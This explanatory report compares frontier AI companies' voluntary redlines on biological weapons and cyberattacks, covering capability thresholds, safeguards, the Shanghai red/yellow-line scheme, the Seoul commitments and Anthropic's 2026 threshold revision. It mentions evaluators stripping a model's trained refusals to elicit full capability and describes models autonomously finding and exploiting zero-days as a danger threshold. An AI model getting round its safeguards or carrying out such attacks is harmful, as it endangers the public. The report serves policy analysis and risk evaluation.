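# Voluntary Redlines on Biological Weapons and Cyberattacks in Frontier AI Company Policies

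## What a voluntary redline is and how companies came to adopt them

A voluntary redline is a level of dangerous capability or risk that an AI developer says it will not pass without stated safeguards, or will not pass at all. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers have published redlines since 2023, mostly for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that could help with a serious cyberattack or carry one out on their own. No law required redlines when the companies began publishing them, and each company chose its own wording.

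The redlines apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an international pledge signed by companies, define frontier systems relative to their competitors, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (quoted from AGORA's copy). Taken literally, the pledge does not bind a developer that falls far enough behind its rivals, however dangerous its models become.

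A developer sets out its redlines in a safety framework. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these documents as plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling a developer's most advanced models before and during deployment. Findings about particular models appear elsewhere: in a system card, which a company publishes when it releases a model, and at some companies in a periodic risk report that covers several models at once. (Lawyers also use "redline" for a marked-up comparison of two drafts, and some companies post such comparisons beside their policies. That is a different thing.)

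### The four parts of a commitment

Most redlines are if-then commitments: if a model reaches a threshold, the company applies a named safeguard or restriction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes whole frameworks as nested commitments of this kind. At a lower threshold, a company might restrict a model to verified users. At a high one, it might not release the model publicly, as Anthropic decided for its Mythos model because of cybersecurity concerns. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, explains the appeal of if-then commitments in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). According to the report, they let a company hold off on protections against a danger that has not arrived, while fixing the point at which it can no longer delay them.

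Such a commitment needs a trigger, a test, a response and someone who decides. OpenAI's line on biology has all four.

The trigger is a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do for the redline to count as reached. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known biological or chemical threat. (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research nonprofit METR, reproduces the wording.) "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, a difference known as uplift. A known threat is one that already exists and could be copied. OpenAI places help with highly dangerous novel threats, which would first have to be designed, in a higher tier, "Critical".

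Testers then check whether a model fits the description. They may ask it biology questions, or run trials in which novices work with and without its help. They also try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by giving it tools, prompting it carefully or removing its trained refusals. In 2025 OpenAI judged that its web research tool, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before the company added safeguards. Results are often borderline like this. A developer rules out a threshold when it has enough evidence that the model falls below it, but failing to rule out a threshold does not show that the model has reached it.

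OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. Safeguards include trained refusals, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. Under trusted access, only vetted users such as security or biomedical researchers get the restricted abilities. Companies also guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the other protections.

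OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the account of how each kind of harm might come about, but the company's leadership can override the group. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July 2026 scorecard of nine developers, the advocacy nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to remove that power. The institute also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

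The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which describe what a model could do without added safeguards, from acceptable deployment thresholds, which concern the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A company can still sell a model that crosses a capability threshold if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. To tell whether the company has kept its promise after a model crosses that threshold, one also needs to know what the company did next and how well the safeguards work.

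### Capability, use and harm

People use the phrase "red line" for at least three different things, and it is easy to slide between them.

Company policies on biological weapons and cyberattacks mostly define their redlines by what a model can do. Testers can look for these capabilities before anyone misuses the model.

A company may also call a use that it forbids its customers a redline. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later faced questions about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He acknowledged that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because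 a human had kept the final decision. Testing a model before release could not settle such a question, because the answer depends on the customer's conduct, which the company may not be able to see.

Finally, a red line may mark an amount of harm that someone judges intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this a risk threshold and give an example: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which makes sense, since a capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to.

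X and Y are hard to fill in. Nuclear engineers can often work from historical failure rates, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers that do exist often come from consulting experts. Developers also have no common figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. The British government, for its own planning, sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage.

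Companies also choose whether to measure a model's absolute risk, which is the total risk it poses, or its marginal risk, which is what it adds to the risk that rival models and other tools already pose. A company that counts only marginal risk can find each of its releases acceptable while total risk rises, a problem the Forum calls "risk creep".

Capability thresholds were supposed to avoid these difficulties, but they only partly do, because they depend heavily on words like "meaningful". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that "meaningful uplift" describes the right concern about biological weapons, but that nobody has defined the phrase quantitatively enough for consistent enforcement. Two honest evaluators could look at the same trial and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

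### The Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines

Most companies avoid the words "red line" in their frameworks and speak of thresholds or critical levels. The clearest exception is a Chinese framework built on red lines and yellow lines, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released it in July 2025. They offered it as a model for developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

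A red line in this scheme is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning, tied to a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Analysts place the lines by considering the model's deployment setting, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. They then sort models into three zones. Green models can go into routine use with continuous monitoring, while yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red model should suspend its development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

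Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed threat modelling before any stronger claim was made. These results describe the models of mid-2025. In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the laboratory's assessment, covering five kinds of risk, down from seven.

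An American company's capability threshold corresponds more closely to the scheme's yellow line than to its red one, since reaching the threshold calls for stronger safeguards but usually not a halt. The red lines can also be vague. One of those for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which doesn't specify by how much, though even a good search engine lowers them a little. The prescribed tests include two sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, but a score on either does not directly measure the outcome that the red line describes.

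In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopted the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework for use with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* was a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. They argue that the same ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can never recall it. They also consider society's capacity to absorb harm, so the same model might fall above or below the line depending on how well prepared a society is when the developer releases it. This approach is sensible as an account of risk but hard to police as a redline, because they recommend a holistic judgment instead of a test for each factor, and an outsider would struggle to show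 that a developer had judged wrongly.

### Why biological weapons and cyberattacks

Ten of the twelve company policies in METR's survey cover both biological weapons and cyberattacks. Naver's policy names biochemical weapons but not cyberattacks, and Cohere's names malware but not biological weapons. Other dangers, such as mass persuasion or models that copy themselves across servers, appear far less often.

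The Frontier Model Forum explains the choice by saying that a risk belongs in a safety framework if AI adds something that existing tools do not, the harm could be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive quickly or prove irreversible. Biological weapons fit these criteria well. An engineered pathogen could kill on a large scale, and historically only well-resourced groups could hope to make one, so a model that replaces some of the missing expertise would allow more people to try. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports a warning from an international group of experts that AI systems are lowering the expertise required for biological misuse as they improve at tasks such as pathogen design. A cyberattack is less likely to kill directly, but it can disrupt several essential services at once, and AI could also reduce the skill an attacker needs.

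The Forum's members had all published frameworks before its list appeared, so the list partly justifies choices they had already made. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) gives a more political reason for concentrating on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons, which is that this focus lets the company protect national security while promoting innovation. Still, the Shanghai framework covers the same two dangers, which suggests that the choice reflects more than the commercial interests of American firms.

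Biological weapons and cyberattacks are also easier to test for than some other dangers, because both have precedents and experts know roughly which steps an attacker would have to complete. Evaluators can ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol or to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a server and retrieve a hidden string. There is no such precedent for a model pursuing its own aims, and the Forum notes that established methods for assessing that danger do not yet exist. The tests for biology and hacking are still not easy to interpret. The same knowledge of biology that helps a poisoner also helps someone looking for a drug, so a developer that stops a model from helping the poisoner may also make it less useful to the drug researcher.

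### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers, including biological and cyber risks, before release, and to protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments did not specify a level of danger at which a company would hold a model back.

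METR introduced that idea in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September that year. Anthropic hoped that other developers would draw on the policy when writing their own. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year.

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, turning the practice of a few firms into an international pledge. Sixteen companies signed, from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to explain how they had chosen the thresholds and what they would do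 if a model reached one. In the strongest clause, each company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. However, the signatories can change their approaches as the science develops, as long as they say so publicly and give reasons.

The list of signatories later grew to twenty. The UK government's record of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) dates the last additions to 7 February 2025. Judging by METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the published frameworks and the signatories that haven't published one, the newcomers appear to have been 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

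By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve describe some protections for deployed models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's policy has none of the three, so it arguably has no redline.

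Since then, companies have revised existing policies more than they have published new ones. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists it at version 3.4. In July the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. The November document from Concordia AI and Z.ai partly fills that gap, though Tse and colleagues frame it as recommendations to developers in general, not as a promise about Z.ai's own models. They do cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of restraint. Vetted security partners examined the model before wider access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

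### What "voluntary" means

Calling a redline voluntary settles three matters: who wrote the rule, who can change it, and who can punish a breach.

Each company writes its own redlines. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer should take input on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company has to approve the result. This creates a conflict of interest. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

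The company can also change its commitment. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that during the first year of its policy it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It judged that this and a few other lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The lapse was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. But the same company had made the rule, found the breach, assessed it and rewritten the rule, and the arrangement would have been the same for a serious lapse. Some developers go further and add a competitor clause, which makes a commitment depend on what other developers do. Google, for instance, has written that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

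Nobody can punish a breach of the Seoul pledge as such, because the signatories attached no penalty to it and gave no one the power to impose one. Computer Weekly asked the British ministry responsible when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds. Campaigners want governments to set the limits themselves. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes how the organisation helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, ahead of the UN General Assembly, to ask governments to coordinate on enforceable boundaries for AI uses, capabilities and behaviours.

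## Where the companies draw the line on biological weapons

Each company writes its own redlines, so two companies can both promise caution about biological weapons but apply it to quite different models. The promises are easier to compare when each threshold is broken into parts: who gets help from the model, what they want to make, which steps the help covers, how much help counts, what tools they would have without the model, and how much harm the weapon could do. Changing any of these parts can change which models reach the threshold. For example, if a company counts only help with both making and using a weapon, a model that helps someone make an agent they could never spread stays below the threshold.

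### Seven companies' thresholds

Anthropic still lists its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, as the latest version. OpenAI's thresholds date from its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), published that April. They reappear almost word for word in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance. When OpenAI (2026) announced that document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after a model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. At the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still listed biological and chemical tests among the company's preparedness evaluations.

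The table paraphrases the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025. Later versions may differ, so readers should check the company's site before relying on any of those five rows. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Policy | Who gets help | To make what | Which steps | How much help, and against what baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
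| Anthropic, known weapons (July 2026) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Making or obtaining, and deploying | "Significantly help"; no baseline in the threshold |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (July 2026) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | New chemical or biological weapons, as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Everything from design to deployment | The model replaces a world-leading specialist; best AI models of 2023 |
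| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Creating | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance"; tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | An expert, or no one if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat; for a model working alone, also a regulated one | Developing, or the full engineering or synthesis cycle | "Enable"; no baseline in the threshold |
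| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN weapons | Set reference scenarios | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta (February 2025) | Less skilled actors for known weapons, skilled ones for the worst | Chemical and biological weapons | A whole threat scenario | The top level requires that the model "uniquely enable" the scenario |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | An actor seeking such a weapon | CBRN weapons | Developing and deploying | Significant uplift |
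| Amazon (February 2025) | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | CBRN weapons | Producing and deploying, reliably | Material uplift beyond public research and tools |
| xAI (August 2025) | Anyone who asks | Chemical and biological weapons | Restricted questions | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 |

xAI's figure is the only number in the last column that measures an amount, and it doesn't measure capability. It measures how often the finished product answers questions that it should refuse. A model could know everything a weapons maker needs and still pass, as long as it refuses reliably, and the figure would be no comfort if someone stole the model weights.

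The other companies define their thresholds in qualitative terms. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that the High threshold leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose that one novice in ten thousand could make a known agent with a model's help, and none could without it. The model would have enabled novices in the sense that matters to a potential victim, but a trial with a hundred participants would almost certainly miss the effect, and the company could honestly report that novices had failed. Anthropic's "significantly help" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean a great deal of help for a few people or a little for many.

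### Baselines and body counts

The baseline year a company chooses affects how much of a model's help counts as uplift. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so everything a chatbot adds counts towards the High threshold. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the comparison excludes any help those models already gave.

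Still, either year is better than a baseline that moves with each release, because a moving baseline allows the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon's comparison with public research and tools has this weakness unless Amazon interprets it as fixed at some date. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no baseline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in 2026, gives the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its chemical and biological tests in general, which suggests what Anthropic would use for this threshold. But a system card describes one model's tests, so Anthropic could use a different baseline in the next card without changing its policy.

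OpenAI now defines the scale of harm in two ways. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to comply with California's law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Both documents nonetheless use the same wording for the biological tiers. This makes sense if the capability triggers the safeguards and the harm figure only explains why the company is worried, but it also means that the harm figure has little effect on which models qualify.

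Anthropic's known-weapons threshold covers weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and does not adopt any legal definition. Under a strict reading of that standard, hardly any known chemical weapon would qualify, since even a devastating attack on one city would not destabilize global systems. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this, because the threshold explicitly names chemical weapons. But readers have to guess how much damage, between that of a single attack and a global collapse, would meet the threshold.

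### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

Anthropic and OpenAI both draw one line at helping novices make known weapons and another at helping experts make new ones. The worry about novices is that a model would multiply the number of people who could attack, since many people have a science degree but very few of them could make a weapon without help. Expert teams are few and a model doesn't add many more, but it could help them make a weapon for which no one has prepared. OpenAI describes the danger at its High threshold as more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents, and the danger at its Critical threshold as a new threat that could kill millions.

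The pairing leaves out experts who want a known weapon. Meta's 2025 framework covered them as a separate outcome. OpenAI's governance framework places a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier, alongside search engines. Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report that a well-resourced group could already make known weapons, so a model would hardly change what the group can do. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Risk Report* that making a task much easier still matters, and that the argument depends on defining "well-resourced" as able to make the weapons anyway.

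Mowshowitz has a point, because a group that could succeed in five years with a large staff might not try, but might well try if a model cut that to one year and three people. Anthropic could reply that, in practice, any model able to save experts that much time and labour would very likely also help the graduate, and so would cross the known-weapons threshold anyway. That is probably true of today's general-purpose models, but it may be less true of specialised biological tools, which can require so much expertise that a novice gets nothing from them.

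A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if someone can connect it to laboratory equipment and it completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. No other policy in the table has an equivalent criterion. Anthropic's thresholds both describe help to people, so they would cover a model that did all the work itself only if that work counted as help.

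### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's higher threshold is the most elaborate in the table. It covers AI systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's test, a model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to get all the way from designing an agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists they would ordinarily need.

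Four footnotes settle most of the vague words:

- The weapons in question are those that could have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- A well-resourced team is, for example, a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. Anthropic adds that it has realistic threat actors in mind.
- "Otherwise" refers to a world in which the team has, for example, only the best AI models of 2023.
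- A "small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds.

These notes make the threshold more precise than the other companies' thresholds and show what evidence would bear on it. An evaluator could roughly imitate a team of recent PhDs with a budget of a few million dollars. "Hundreds" also sets a high standard, because a model that supplies a skill held by a few thousand people worldwide would not meet it.

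The threshold also rests on the empirical claim that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier". The main barrier could instead be access to materials, hands-on laboratory skill, or the time it takes to work through many failures. In that case, a model that removed the barrier could make an attack far more likely without meeting the threshold, because it would not have replaced a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card lists tacit laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and acquisition bottlenecks among the factors that determine whether a model's help turns into real danger.

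Mowshowitz presses this objection in *Claude Opus 4.8*. He grants that the lack of a Nobel-calibre virologist is one barrier, but argues that many other barriers form a layered defence, and he presumes that a well-funded state operation would have a chance with only second-tier virologists. He also doubts that a model needs to help with every stage to be dangerous, since a team missing one piece needs only that piece. Anthropic's restated test partly allows for this, because the team has to complete the work "using the model" but the model need not do every step. However, the test applies only when the missing piece is the specialist.

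### What changed in May 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold at systems able to "significantly help threat actors" (for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing) to create or obtain and deploy weapons. The threshold covered only weapons with the potential for damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Version 3.3 replaced this with the present wording on 26 May 2026.

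Anthropic prints the old and new thresholds side by side in the Opus 4.8 system card and calls the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It adds that its earlier arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model does not cross the new one.

Anthropic claims that models it cleared under the old wording stay cleared under the new one. That would also be true if the new wording made the threshold much harder to reach. The claim does not address the more worrying possibility that a model that would have failed under the old wording could now be cleared.

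There is good reason to think this could happen. The old wording required a model to help significantly, while the new one requires it to replace a particular kind of person, and a model can help an expert a great deal without replacing anyone. Anthropic's description of Opus 4.8 shows that the difference matters in practice. Anthropic found the model's answers consistent with saving even experts in these fields substantial time, and acknowledged uncertainty about how far the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. Faster work by an expert team is a natural example of what the old wording covered, but the new wording does not cover it unless the speed-up is so great that the team no longer needs its specialist.

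Mowshowitz calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and the change a weakening of the policy, though he can see why someone might prefer the new position. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also describes "a revision that raises the bar". Earlier versions of the policy support this reading. When Anthropic first added a higher threshold in March 2025, it described capabilities that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs. The 2025 and early 2026 versions both concerned the amount of help, and replacement became the test only in May. Anthropic's changelog also says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold, a stronger description than the "mostly clarificatory" it had used for its edits of early April.

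The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is how it applied the old text. Under version 3.1, it judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model had not reached the threshold, citing the model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. These weaknesses are ways a model falls short of a leading specialist, but they are not obviously reasons to deny that it gives significant help. Anthropic thus seems to have been using something like the new standard before writing it down, and in that sense the rewording did bring the text into line with the company's intent. But outsiders had only the text to go on, and a company that reads its promise more narrowly than the words suggest, then changes the words to match, has weakened the promise the public could see.

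The new threshold is easier to reach in one respect, so critics overstate the change when they call it strictly harder. It requires potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the old wording required far more. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the line now but would not have in April. The explicit 2023 baseline may also make the threshold easier to reach, since the old text would have let Anthropic compare a model with more recent tools.

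These concessions probably should not count for much. A team able to design a new pandemic agent could hardly know in advance whether it would be as bad as COVID-19 or several times worse, so that difference will decide few cases. But the difference between helping an expert and replacing one matters for models that Anthropic already sells. Together, the changes revise the threshold, making it clearer and, for the models of 2026, harder to reach.

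*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also argues that Anthropic should have run new evaluations once the threshold had changed. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, reasoning that Mythos Preview was more capable and had already stayed below the old threshold. The criticism is weaker than it looks. If the new threshold is harder to reach, a model that stayed below the old one does not need to be tested again, except for COVID-sized harm, and Anthropic's reasons for clearing Mythos Preview did not depend on the size of the harm.

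### The missing R and N

Both of Anthropic's thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. The 2025 versions of its policy, through *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons were gone from the table by version 3.1, in April 2026. Anthropic doesn't list this change in its notes on that version, so it most likely made the change in February's complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In a separate row of the current table, on automated research, Anthropic names weapons development as a field where very fast progress would be dangerous, but says its evaluations for that row will focus on AI research for now.

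OpenAI also treats nuclear and radiological threats separately. The Preparedness Framework lists them as a research category, which means that OpenAI studies them but has not set a threshold. In the governance framework, OpenAI argues that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the question outside a classified setting. These reasons are plausible in the case of nuclear weapons but less convincing for a radiological device, which needs no fissile material or secret design. The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all cover the full CBRN category, at least on paper.

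### Three invented models

The differences are easiest to see with cases. Imagine three models, each with a single dangerous ability and no others.

Aster helps a biology graduate copy a known agent and use it, with catastrophic results. The graduate could not have done this with any other tool. Birch helps an expert team that is already developing a new weapon far worse than COVID-19. The team has a world-leading specialist and would have succeeded without Birch, but Birch halves the time the team needs. Cedar helps a team design and deploy a new weapon far worse than COVID-19. This team has several million dollars and a few recent PhDs in the relevant fields, but no world-leading specialist. Without Cedar, it would have needed one and could not have found one.

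| Policy | Aster (graduate, known agent) | Birch (faster experts) | Cedar (replaces the specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before 26 May 2026 | Known-weapons threshold | Novel-weapons threshold, if halving the time is significant help | Novel-weapons threshold |
| Anthropic, now | Known-weapons threshold | Below both | Novel-weapons threshold |
| OpenAI | High | Probably below both | Critical |
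| Google DeepMind (2025) | Reached, if the added harm is severe | Depends on the team's resources | Depends on whether the team counts as medium-resourced |
| Meta (2025) | Top level | Middle level | Top level |
| Microsoft (2025) | Reached | Reached, if the uplift is significant | Reached |
| Amazon (2025) | Reached | Below | Below, if recent PhDs count as experts |
| xAI (2025) | Depends on refusals | Depends on refusals | Depends on refusals |

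Aster crosses the capability threshold at every, or nearly every, company that sets one. The companies differ on Birch, which is also the only model whose classification at Anthropic changed in May. At OpenAI, Birch's classification depends on the meaning of "enable", because a model reaches Critical if it can "enable" an expert to develop a novel threat. One would not normally say that Birch enabled a team that was going to succeed regardless. A stricter reader could answer that Birch enabled the team to succeed this year rather than later.

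Cedar is surely the more frightening model, but it may fall below Amazon's threshold while Aster reaches it, because Amazon's wording concerns people who are not experts. Small changes to the cases also matter. If Cedar's weapon were only about as harmful as COVID-19, Cedar would not have reached Anthropic's old threshold but would reach the new one. If the graduate could have done the same work with a good chatbot from 2023, Aster would still reach OpenAI's High threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline. It would be unclear whether Aster reached Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, which has no stated baseline.

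A real model as capable as Birch would very probably help the graduate too, because models do not gain abilities one at a time. Anthropic already applies its known-weapons protections by default to new models at the public frontier, so a real Birch would have those protections when it went on sale. Since May, however, it would not require the extra work that Anthropic reserves for novel weapons, which includes extending the same protections to more kinds of use.

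## Where the companies draw the line on cyberattacks

Cyber thresholds tend to describe the attack in more detail than the attacker, because a model with the right tools can carry out an entire cyberattack. Most biological thresholds describe a person whom the model helps, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

A company's cyberattack threshold can specify five things. The first is autonomy, or how much of the attack the model completes without a person. The second is how well defended the target is. A hardened system is one whose owners have installed the latest fixes and closed the usual ways in. The third is whether the model must find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Many attackers instead use flaws that are already public, hoping that the victim hasn't installed the fix. The last two are the number of systems the model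 can attack and the damage that would follow.

A threshold that requires a model to both find new flaws and act fully autonomously would miss two kinds of dangerous model. One might find zero-days but need an expert to steer it, while the other might break into thousands of badly maintained servers on its own using known flaws.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's definitions come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, but it was still applying these thresholds in September.

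A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways of doing so: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". End-to-end means every step of the attack, from finding a way in to doing the damage. OpenAI introduces the two ways with "including", so a model could in principle reach High by removing some other bottleneck.

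A model can also reach Critical by either of two routes. In the first, a "tool-augmented" model, meaning one that can use other software, finds zero-days and turns them into "functional" exploits (working methods of using a flaw) "of all severity levels". It must do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". In the second, the model plans and carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

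OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ more in novelty than in autonomy, since a model at High already automates attacks. A model can reach High using flaws and methods that attackers already know, while Critical requires either zero-days or new strategies. Critical also specifies "hardened" targets rather than "reasonably hardened" ones, and a model that qualifies through zero-days must be able to exploit many such targets.

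OpenAI's account of the harms fits this reading. At High, it worries that automation will increase the volume of existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At Critical, it worries that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The consequence is also much heavier at Critical, where OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

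OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or whether a model must produce exploits at every level of severity or only at the highest. Its restatements also vary a little. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) leaves out "tool-augmented", which probably changes nothing, because the plain-language summary in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model "with the right tools and access". But the summary also replaces "hardened real-world critical systems" with the looser "well-protected systems". A browser on a home computer may be well protected without being critical in the way that a power station's controls are.

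### How a threat model becomes a threshold

Companies use threat modelling to turn a general worry about hacking into a specific threshold. They work out who might attack, what steps the attackers would take, and what currently stops them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the process, drawing on discussions among the Forum's member companies.

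Analysts begin with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and look for precedents like NotPetya, a malware outbreak that crippled companies around the world in 2017. They then write a scenario that names the attacker, the flaw exploited, the techniques and the likely damage. They divide the attack into a "kill chain", the sequence of steps the attacker must complete, then identify the steps where attackers usually get stuck and ask whether a model would enable them to complete those steps.

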